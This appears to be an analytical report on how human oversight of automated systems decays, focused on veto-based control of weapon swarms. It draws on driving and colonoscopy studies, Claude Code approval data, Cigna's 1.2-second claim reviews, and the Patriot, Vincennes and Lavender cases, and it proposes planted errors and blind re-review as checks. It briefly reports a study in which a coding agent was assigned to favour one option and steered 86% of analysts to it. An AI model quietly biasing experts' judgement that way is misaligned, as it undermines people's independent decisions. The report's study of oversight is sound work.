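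Three sessions are much shorter than a deployment. Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 volunteers for about a month as they drove cars with partial automation. Ten of the cars could stay centered in the lane as well as control their speed. By the end of the month, their drivers were more than twice as likely as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement while the system was on, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

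This is trust drift over a realistic period and in ordinary use, though with only ten people. It measures attention, so it doesn't show how many of the system's mistakes the drivers would have missed. Drivers can also see the road for themselves and have a strong personal interest in not crashing. A swarm operator lacks that view and that personal risk, and might well drift further.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

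In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly use such a system perform when it is off.

The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the AI system arrived and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*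 reports that AI exposure was still associated with lower detection in an analysis that also accounted for the patients' age and sex.

The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior", and that they were surprised to see it in doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised, so the two periods may have differed in patient mix or seasonal effects. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the fall may have happened because the doctors were busier. The fall was also larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers hadn't expected this, but it would happen if some of those centres' rates had been high by chance during the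 first three months.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after it was removed. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

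| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Between the first phase and the last, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

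Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If both results are right, the effect wears off after doctors stop using AI. That sounds more like a habit of looking less carefully than like lost skill, which should take longer to come back. The paper also mentions an earlier study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had AI, which would fit this explanation. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a modest decline. For the experienced doctors, its result is compatible with a drop of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase.

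Both studies measured people working without the machine, which a swarm operator never does. Neither tested what doctors do when the AI marks the wrong thing. The studies are more relevant to errors that an operator has to spot without help from the software, such as a friendly truck at the edge of the picture.

### Noticing that a machine has become less reliable

Reduced checking does most harm when the machine gets worse and nobody announces it. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how far reliability has to fall before people report it. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect phone screens for scratches. The aid was right 75% or 90% of the time during training. Over the next 100 items, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10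 percentage points, and participants pressed a button if they thought it had dropped permanently.

By the end of the 100 items, a typical participant had an even chance of having reported a fall of 2.5 points from 75%, or one of 4.6 points from 90%. After only 20 items, the estimated fall needed for an even chance was more than 15 points from either starting level, which is larger than any fall in the experiment.

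Tan and colleagues think that a reliable start leads people to dismiss early mistakes as chance. Their model's coefficients also imply many false reports. When nothing had changed, a typical participant reported a fall within 100 items about 31% of the time with the 75% aid and about 9% of the time with the 90% aid. With a real fall of 5 points, the figures were 68% and 55%. People with the better aid therefore distinguished real falls from imaginary ones at least as well, and most of the difference seems to be that they wanted more evidence before reporting a fall, which signal detection theory calls a stricter criterion.

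These participants had an easier job than a swarm operator. They knew the aid might deteriorate, had been told to watch for this, and checked its individual outputs. The drops in the aid's reliability were also very large by the standards of a weapon. Suppose a software update doubles the swarm's error rate from 1% to 2%. In a month of 1,000 announcements, an operator who recognised every error would see about 20 instead of about 10, roughly enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. An operator who opened one picture in ten would need about ten months to gather the same evidence.

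### Coding agents and the move from approval to interruption

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent that writes and runs software, has produced far more data on long-term supervision than any experiment. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) covers a period when the agent by default asked users to approve each action. Users could switch on automatic approval and could interrupt the agent while it worked.

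People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users, so the increase in automatic approval may not mean that users were drifting towards rubber-stamping.

In this report's terms, the experienced users had moved themselves from consent to a veto. They may not have been supervising less, because approving each action may have involved little supervision. Somebody who clicks "approve" on a hundred small steps, most of them harmless, may understand less of what is happening than somebody who lets the agent run, follows its progress and stops it when it goes wrong. Anthropic takes this view and argues against rules that would make people approve every action.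 Airline pilots may have made a similar adjustment. Bhana (2010) writes in *Trust but Verify* that experienced pilots have developed strategies against complacency.

The interruption figures are weaker evidence than they seem, however. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse it when asked, without interrupting, so some of the rise may come from experienced users interrupting actions they would once have refused. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may give it harder tasks, on which interruptions are more common. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often. An interruption may also add a new idea rather than correct a mistake, so the count doesn't measure what share of mistakes users catch.

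Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is what the accurate-automation reading predicts, and the measured success rate makes it more persuasive evidence than a drop in interventions alone.

Other Anthropic data are much less comforting. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published that August, reports 97%. The objection rate therefore fell from 7% to 3% in about five months. The agent may have improved, the mix of users and requests may have changed, or people may have stopped reading. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they were willing to object to something they cared about.

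The August article also describes a test in which researchers replaced one permission request in a coding study with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Of the 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Because the rate fell within a session, the decline is closer to tiredness or habitual clicking than to trust drift, and a single test can't show whether the rate is lower than it was a year ago. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated replacement for these requests, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that a 97% approval rate reflects careful agreement.

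Active involvement doesn't guarantee independent judgement either. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked through a statistical problem with a coding agent that researchers had randomly assigned to favour one option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, the option's merits can't explain why so many agreed.

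Some people reduce checking deliberately. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a team that looks for the least time people can spend on review without increasing incidents or the number of changes it later has to undo. This is a sensible approach because the team would find out if it had cut too much. An armed force could do the same only if it knew how many of its strikes were wrong.

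### Why long studies are hard to interpret

No public study appears to have followed the operators of an autonomous weapon for months and measured how often they checked it. Some civilian studies have lasted long enough, but the machine or its work changed during them. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic released new models while it was collecting its data. The Norwegian doctors kept the same AI software, but their last phase included more patients with symptoms than their first. The software and the work would change even more for a swarm in a war, as developers release updates and the enemy adapts.

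Trust can also build up in an institution, as the US Army's trust in Patriot did after the 1991 Gulf War. A study of individual operators would miss this, because new recruits would arrive already trusting the machine.

### A veto rate that falls from 2% to 0.5%

Suppose a large unit's swarms announce 10,000 engagements in the first quarter of a year, and its operators veto 200 of them (2%). In the last quarter, they veto 50 out of 10,000 (0.5%). Suppose also that 50 of the first quarter's engagements are wrong and the operators veto 40 of those, so their other 160 vetoes are false.

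The veto rate may fall during a long deployment because the software has improved, so that it makes fewer mistakes and no longer flags doubtful vehicles as targets. The front may have moved to open country, where tanks are easy to recognise. The operators may have learned that an odd outline usually means camouflage netting, and stopped vetoing correct strikes on netted vehicles. They may also be checking less, opening a quarter as many pictures as before.

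| | Wrong engagements | Errors caught | False vetoes | Catch rate | Wrong strikes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 50 | 40 | 160 | 80% | 10 |
| Last quarter: better software | 10 | 8 | 42 | 80% | 2 |
| Last quarter: easier targets | 10 | 8 | 42 | 80% | 2 |
| Last quarter: better-informed operators | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 10 |
| Last quarter: declining checks | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% | 40 |

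Reviewing the vetoes would help show whether the operators have become better informed. If they have, 80% of their remaining vetoes are right, compared with 16% to 20% in the other cases. Reviewing the first quarter's vetoes would also help. If 120 of those 200 had been right, better knowledge alone could not have brought the veto rate below 1.2%, because the operators would still have had those 120 errors to stop.

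To separate the rest, the unit needs evidence from outside its normal log. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Catch rate on planted errors | New crew on the same announcements | Weeks after a software update | Weeks after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | Steady | Vetoes about as rarely | Veto rate drops in a step when the improved version arrives | More vetoes, nearly all false |
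| Easier targets | Steady | Vetoes about as rarely | No change; the rate follows the area instead | More vetoes, nearly all false |
| Better-informed operators | Steady or higher | Vetoes more, but the extra vetoes are false | More false vetoes until operators learn the new version's quirks | More vetoes, mostly false |
| Declining checks | Falls | Vetoes more and catches errors that the old crew missed | No change if operators trust the new version as much; otherwise more vetoes, some of them right | More vetoes, including many real errors |

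Planting errors is the clearest way to measure how checking changes over a deployment. Twenty planted errors per quarter would be enough to notice a fall in the share operators catch from 80% to 20%, but reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 290 per quarter. Each quarter's cases should be new but as hard as the earlier ones. Operators who have seen the cases before may catch more errors without checking more, as rising scores in airport tests suggest. If testers draw cases from the new, easier terrain, they could miss a decline in checking.

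Comparing new crews with old ones takes little extra effort, because armed forces rotate people anyway. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation to protect overseers' attention. But the newcomers need to judge the same announcements as the old crew, in the same weeks and with similar training. They should also start before the old crew tells them which announcements they can safely ignore.

Comparing veto rates before and after an accident is the least reliable of these comparisons. A commander whose swarm has just hit a friendly truck will probably restrict where it can attack, which changes the targets just as the operators become more careful. If vetoes rise and many of the extra ones turn out to be right, that is strong evidence that errors had been getting through before. If few are right, the machine may be accurate, or frightened operators may be vetoing everything without looking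 any more closely.

Several of these changes would probably happen together. Suppose the software improves and the operators also check one-fourth as often. Ten engagements are then wrong, the operators catch two, and eight wrong strikes go ahead, which is fewer than the ten at the start of the year. The operators could reasonably argue that they had adapted to a better machine. But if an update or a new kind of decoy brings errors back to 50 a quarter, then 40 wrong strikes will go ahead each quarter, and operators who open so few pictures will take about four times as long to notice the increase.

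## Decision times, operator logs and independent second reviews

Even when operators never veto anything, a unit can record which pictures they open and whether they spend two seconds or twenty on an announcement. It can collect these records, called process traces, for every engagement, whereas it can plant only a few errors a month.

### What a log can record when nobody objects

For each announcement, the swarm's software could record whether and when the operator opened the picture, which other views they opened, and any questions they asked the system. An eye tracker could also record where they looked.

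| Trace | If it is missing | If it is present |
|---|---|---|
| Picture opened | The operator can't have checked the target | They may only have glanced at it |
| Thermal view or map of friendly units opened | They can't have caught an error that only this view reveals | They may have misread it |
| Gaze on the picture | They almost certainly didn't inspect it | They may have looked at a tractor without recognising it |
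| Question to the system | Means little, since most targets raise no question | They had a doubt, but the same machine answered it |
| More than a second or two spent | They had no time for most checks | They may have been thinking about another drone |

Operator logs can show whether someone opened a picture only if the screen is designed to record it. If every picture appears automatically, the log is the same whether the operator studied it or was away from the screen. Requiring a click to open the picture provides evidence that the operator looked, but takes perhaps a second of the veto window. The time of the click also helps to distinguish between reasons for not vetoing. An operator who opened the picture with one second left probably ran out of time.

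Decision time is hard to interpret by itself because some targets are easy to identify. A unit could ask people who know neither the machine's label nor the operator's time to rate a sample of pictures for difficulty. An operator who spends four seconds on both easy and difficult pictures is probably not checking much, while one who spends three seconds on the easy pictures and eleven on the difficult ones is responding to something in them. The software's confidence score would be a poor substitute for these ratings because its worst mistakes may have high scores.

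### How well traces predict caught errors

In the spacecraft experiment by Manzey and colleagues, most of the students who missed the error had still opened every reading they needed. Only the students who caught the error had slowed down, so in that experiment the time students took was more useful than the record of which readings they opened.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the link with time was weaker. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether the answers an AI agent had found by searching the web were correct. Half were wrong. Participants could read the agent's record of its steps, look at its screenshots and use a browser themselves. They used both a standard display and a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

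| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average time when they missed a wrong answer | 252 seconds | 234 seconds |
| Share of all answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence when they missed a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the standard display, participants took 19 seconds longer on average when they caught a wrong answer than when they missed one, but the standard deviations were 63 and 93 seconds. With the new display, they took slightly longer when they missed one. A supervisor couldn't have identified the missed errors from the times alone. The published percentages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one made them faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors.

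The study was small, and its soft limit of five minutes per answer probably made the times more similar. It also provides little evidence about very short times, because all the participants made a real effort.

It also matters what people look at. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant used the agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart held only two. A swarm operator who opens the machine's description of a target but never the picture is similarly relying on the machine's account without checking it.

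Decision times and operator logs are therefore much better evidence that a check didn't happen than that it worked. An operator who opened 5% of the pictures can't have caught many errors, but one who opened all of them may have caught most of the errors or hardly any.

### The 1.2-second reviews at Cigna

Decision times were the main evidence in a dispute over the American health insurer Cigna. The company uses a process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), in which software compares the code for a test or treatment with the diagnoses Cigna accepts as a reason for it. If they don't match, a medical director, who is a doctor employed by Cigna, signs off on the denial.

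In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which at 1.2 seconds each would take about 40 hours. Every month the company sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

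The 1.2-second average doesn't show how the doctors divided their time among claims. A doctor who spent a minute on one claim in 50 and no time on the rest would have the same average. But however they divided it, at most 12% of the claims can have received ten seconds or more. For comparison, Cigna's dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve care in advance, according to a later report by the same outlets, which the doctors' group PNHP reposted. Four minutes is 200 times the 1.2-second average, and some medical directors reportedly complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

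Cigna replied that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the software merely matches codes, and that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically. The software approves those claims by itself, so the 94% figure doesn't show how carefully doctors reviewed the rest. In Cigna (2025), its formal answer to a patients' lawsuit, the company admitted using PxDx to determine whether services were medically necessary but denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

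The company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), but didn't offer another. It argued that the figure wouldn't prove the patients' case anyway. It said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could work efficiently because the policies already drew on the medical literature.

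The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the lawsuit go ahead. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plans' plain language. At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' account of the reviews was true, so the ruling wasn't a finding about what the doctors did.

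Cigna also won dismissal of all the claims for unpaid benefits, because the patients hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six patients lost their remaining claims as well, because Cigna's records contained no PxDx denial letters for them and they had no evidence to the contrary. By August 2026, three years after the report, no court had decided whether the 1.2-second figure was right. The two sides were still questioning witnesses, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the trial date was 30 November 2027.

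### Fast experts and staged checks

Cigna's defence amounts to saying that an expert with a good rule can be both fast and right. That's true if the only question is whether a code is on a list, which a doctor can check in a second. But the software has already checked the list, so the doctor adds something only when the list gives the wrong result. One of the denied claims was for a vitamin D test that had confirmed the deficiency the patient's doctor suspected. A medical director could have learned this only by opening the patient's file, and former employees told ProPublica that medical directors didn't see the files.

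An experienced operator may recognise a tank in one second, but nobody can open and read a radio report of its crew's surrender that quickly. A short decision time is best used to work out which checks the operator could have made, and this also applies to the reported 20-second checks of targets in Gaza. Testing operators with planted errors can show whether fast ones also catch mistakes.

Operators can also produce these records without properly checking the target. If a unit counts the pictures they open, they will open pictures, and if it sets a minimum of ten seconds per decision, many will just wait ten seconds. Slowing down for difficult targets is harder to fake because the operator has to work out which targets are difficult, which is a good part of the check.

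### Blind re-review

To find out whether the strikes that nobody vetoed were right, someone has to judge them again. For the swarm, this could be done through a blind re-review, in which a second person judges each strike without seeing the machine's verdict.

1. Investigators draw a random sample of the strikes that operators didn't veto.
2. They remove the machine's label and score, and anything that shows what the operator did.
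3. They mix in recordings of vehicles that the swarm left alone. Without these, the reviewer would know that the machine had called every vehicle in the sample a target.
4. The reviewer writes down what each object is.
5. Where the reviewer disagrees with the machine, investigators look for further evidence, such as later images of the wreck.

The sample has to be random because complaints are a poor guide to errors. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, and the people in a wrongly attacked vehicle are much less able to object.

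In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, Ghanem (2026) explains why reviewers should not see the machine's verdict before forming their own view. A reviewer who sees it first tends to miss the same errors as the machine, and so is no longer an independent check. The vitamin D case is a single example that fits this explanation. When the patient appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, which the patient could hardly have documented without a test. An outside doctor then read the medical record and found the test justified.

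During live operations, a unit could also show the operator the picture first on, say, one announcement in twenty, and have them record what they see before the label appears a few seconds later. Ghanem recommends tracking how often reviewers record a judgement first and how often they then disagree with the machine. The delay uses up part of the veto window, so this method wouldn't suit missile defence.

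Ghanem also proposes comparing operators' veto rate with the machine's measured error rate, and concludes that someone who never overrules a machine with a non-zero error rate "is not reviewing". That conclusion is too strong, because an attentive operator may be right never to veto when errors are rare and the operator has poor information.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Reviewers miss errors too, but investigators can estimate how many by comparing two independent reviews. Suppose two people separately judge the same 2,000 unvetoed strikes. One finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, and investigators confirm them all. Together the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 errors.

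The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12 errors, or half. If the second reviewer finds half of all errors, the 10 they found are half of the total:

estimated errors = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

An estimated four errors escaped both reviewers. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate is rough because only six errors were found by both reviewers, and a commonly used 95% interval for the total number of errors runs from about 17 to 31.

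The estimate can then be used to calculate the share of errors that operators caught. Suppose the swarm announced 10,000 engagements in a month, and operators vetoed 50, of which 45 were real errors. If the 2,000 strikes are a random sample of the 9,950 that went ahead, 20 errors in the sample imply about 100 among all 9,950. Operators would then have caught 45 of about 145 errors, or 31%.

### Reviewers who share the same faulty picture

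The calculation assumes that an error missed by one reviewer is no more likely to be missed by the other. Suppose the sample also contained 20 strikes on tanks whose crews had already surrendered, which the pictures didn't show. Neither reviewer finds these errors. Their lists still contain 12 and 10 errors with 6 in common, so the estimate is still 20, but the true number is 40. The operators' catch rate is then about 18% rather than 31%.

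The estimate is also too low if some errors are merely harder to see than others. Suppose there are 40 errors, and each reviewer finds 90% of the 20 easy ones and 10% of the 20 hard ones. Each then finds 20 errors, about 16 of which the other also finds. Together they find 24 and miss 16, but the formula gives a total of 20 × 20 / 16 = 25 errors, which implies that they missed only one.

Ghanem uses an equation from research on software reliability that accounts for the difference. He applies it to a program that writes code and another that checks it, but it works the same way for two reviewers:

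P(both miss) = m₁·m₂ + Cov(m₁, m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the reviewers' average miss rates, and the covariance measures how much the errors that are hard for one reviewer to catch are also hard for the other. In this example each reviewer misses half of the errors, so if their misses were independent, both reviewers would miss the same 25% of errors. The covariance adds 16 percentage points, for a total of 41%.

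Reviewers who have never met can still make the same mistakes. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

It would help more to give one reviewer different evidence, such as footage from a second drone, the radio log or a report from troops who reached the wreck. That reviewer could find errors that weren't visible in the original picture. But if each reviewer mostly finds errors that the other can't, they will have few in common, and the formula's estimate will be too high rather than too low. The number of confirmed errors is still a minimum that doesn't depend on the formula.

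### Reviews that come after the strike

The outside doctor overturned the vitamin D denial seven months after the test, and Cigna then paid the $350 bill. A later review can't undo a death from a wrong strike. Ghanem would use after-the-fact audits mainly for actions that can be undone or independently verified, and have a person approve each severe or irreversible one if there is time. He is writing about software, but by that standard a second review after a strike can't make up for a weak veto.

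A second review can still prevent later mistaken strikes if it comes quickly. Suppose an update raises the error rate of a swarm that attacks 1,000 targets a month to 5%, and its operators notice nothing. A random sample of 100 strikes would contain about five errors, and a reviewer who spent a minute on each strike could finish in under two hours. If the unit got the result within a week, about 12 mistaken strikes would have gone ahead. If it took seven months, there would have been about 350.

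## Investigations of weapon systems whose operators did not object

Armed forces don't seem to publish reviews of randomly chosen strikes, but they investigate some that go badly wrong. Most of the public evidence about real operators and real targets comes from these investigations and from press reports. In the cases below, the operators usually approved the attack, and only Patriot, an American air defence system, had a mode that gave them a veto.

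| Case | What the machine reported | If nobody had acted | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, 2003 (Patriot) | A missile homing on the battery's radar | Attack in automatic mode, no attack in semi-automatic mode | About a minute |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 (Patriot) | A ballistic missile that didn't exist | No attack, because the launchers were on standby | None between the order to ready the launchers and the launch |
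| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 (USS Vincennes) | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | No attack | About seven minutes from take-off |
| Suspected militants in Gaza, from 2023 (Lavender) | A name | No attack | Reportedly about 20 seconds |
| School in Minab, Iran, 2026 (Maven) | A military facility | No attack | Usually 24 to 48 hours for the last review |

### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot's radar tracks an object, its software classifies it, and a crew in a control station sees the result on a screen. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the system in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort the missile in flight.

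John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. He writes that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and misidentification is much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

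In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to run each step of an engagement. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down. Hawley says the Army came home "very full of itself", began to trust the automatic mode without good reason, and then reduced its crews' training and experience.

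In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against this, but it had no effect. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) discusses the same subject and includes a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. Patriot's automatic mode is closest to the sixth step, which gives the operator a limited time to veto, like level 4 on Sharkey's scale.

### The Tornado

In March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq. The software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew thought it was attacking them. They fired and killed both men in the Tornado.

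The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the battery crew had about a minute to decide. They interrogated the aircraft's identification equipment and got no response, probably because it had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't easily consult anyone with a wider view of the airspace. The board also criticised the software's broad definition of an anti-radiation missile, and training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. It concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

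On this account, the crew did check, but the check misled them. They probably agreed with the machine, but their agreement meant little because they had almost no independent information.

It is less clear whether the crew approved the launch or failed to stop it. Hawley blames both 2003 shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode, while the British board says the crew decided to fire. Either way, a minute was not enough time to prevent the launch, although it was far longer than the five-second minimum that ARI has proposed for veto windows.

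### The F/A-18 and the second look

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before any launch. Crews left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. In effect, operators now had to approve a launch, instead of only being able to stop one.

The arrangement failed in less than two weeks. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, which the director either didn't know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. Using its own seeker, the interceptor searched for a missile but found a US Navy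 F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

If Hawley is right, the director did not approve the launch, even though a log of this engagement would seem to show approval by recording a human order followed by a launch. A recorded act is evidence of consent only if the person knew what the act would do.

The Air Force then took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles in that war. This was safe partly because Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles, which often arrive before a unit can get the Air Force's permission to fire.

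### The disputed reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general officer reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the engagement. The board thought there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley considers this judgment an obvious case of hindsight bias. He says the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do, and he doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

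The evidence may have been available even though hardly any crew would have acted on it. The Army could test this by replaying the recording without warning in other trained crews' simulator sessions. If nine crews in ten aborted the launch, the director did unusually badly, but if only one in ten did, the reprimand would punish one officer for a weakness that most crews shared.

Hawley has a stake in this argument because the shootdowns vindicated him, but he wrote his warning in a 1992 paper, 11 years before they happened, so it can't be hindsight. A warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened". I would put it slightly less strongly, because a warning that gives no date or frequency will usually come true eventually.

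### Two of eleven, or two in millions

Hawley counts 11 ballistic missile engagements in the 2003 war. Two of these were shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the other nine were presumably against actual ballistic missiles. The shootdowns make up 18% of the engagements, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, instead used the number of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat as the denominator in its 2005 report on Patriot. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot batteries, which created millions of such chances. With that many chances, even a very unlikely failure will happen now and then.

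Both figures are fair descriptions of the same war, but neither gives the catch rate, which is the share of errors the crews caught. Calculating it requires knowing how many false tracks the crews stopped, and no public count seems to exist. The rate would be 91% if they stopped 20 (20 of 22 errors) and zero if they stopped none.

The board's explanation was close to Hawley's. It found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, that batteries lacked a good picture of the wider air battle, and that Patriot operated largely automatically, relying on crews who had learned to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, which Iraq never mounted. The board wanted operators to have more control.

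The Army did make changes, and Hawley thinks the most important was accepting that the system is sometimes wrong. Crews now train on incidents like those of 2003 and learn to query the system about its classifications, and more people oversee the decision to fire. But as of 2017 training was not substantially longer, and operators still moved on before they became really proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. Testers know what every target is, so the tests are useful evidence, though Hawley gives no numbers. He concludes that an automated weapon is fully autonomous in practice if the "warm body" at the controls is badly trained.

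### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft and displayed information about it, but it didn't propose this attack, and the captain had to authorise any launch. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the system's recordings with what the crew had reported. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had told the captain it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted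 how the crew read its data.

The crew departed from a correct machine output, and the result was far worse than if they had accepted it. But nobody seems to have looked at the correct altitude and deliberately overruled the computer. The ship's large screens didn't show altitude, so people had to read it as a number on a smaller display and work out for themselves whether it was going up or down.

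Anyone who judges supervision by how often people disagree with the machine would therefore have to give the Vincennes crew credit for the disagreement.

The downing of Iran Air Flight 655 also makes it harder to know what to teach operators. Training them to trust their displays might have saved the airliner, but it contributed to the loss of the Tornado. Both crews needed a second source that could show in time whether the aircraft was a threat. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate near the Vincennes, later wrote that he had judged the airliner not to be a threat.

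### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published a report by Yuval Abraham on an Israeli system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software compared people in Gaza with known militants and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. An officer approved each target before an attack. Nobody held a veto, because without the officer's approval the name would have stayed on a list.

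The officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that the target was a man. One told the magazine that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The army had earlier checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. After that, according to the sources, the army no longer required officers to look at the intelligence behind each name.

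If these figures are right, checking all 37,000 names would have taken about 206 hours, and about 3,700 of the people would not have been militants. Officers who caught 80% of those errors would have rejected at least 8% of the names. No rejection rate is public, but checking the target's sex could not produce a rate close to 8% unless most of the people wrongly listed were women. It would not catch a man who was listed because he shares a militant's name or has been given a militant's old phone.

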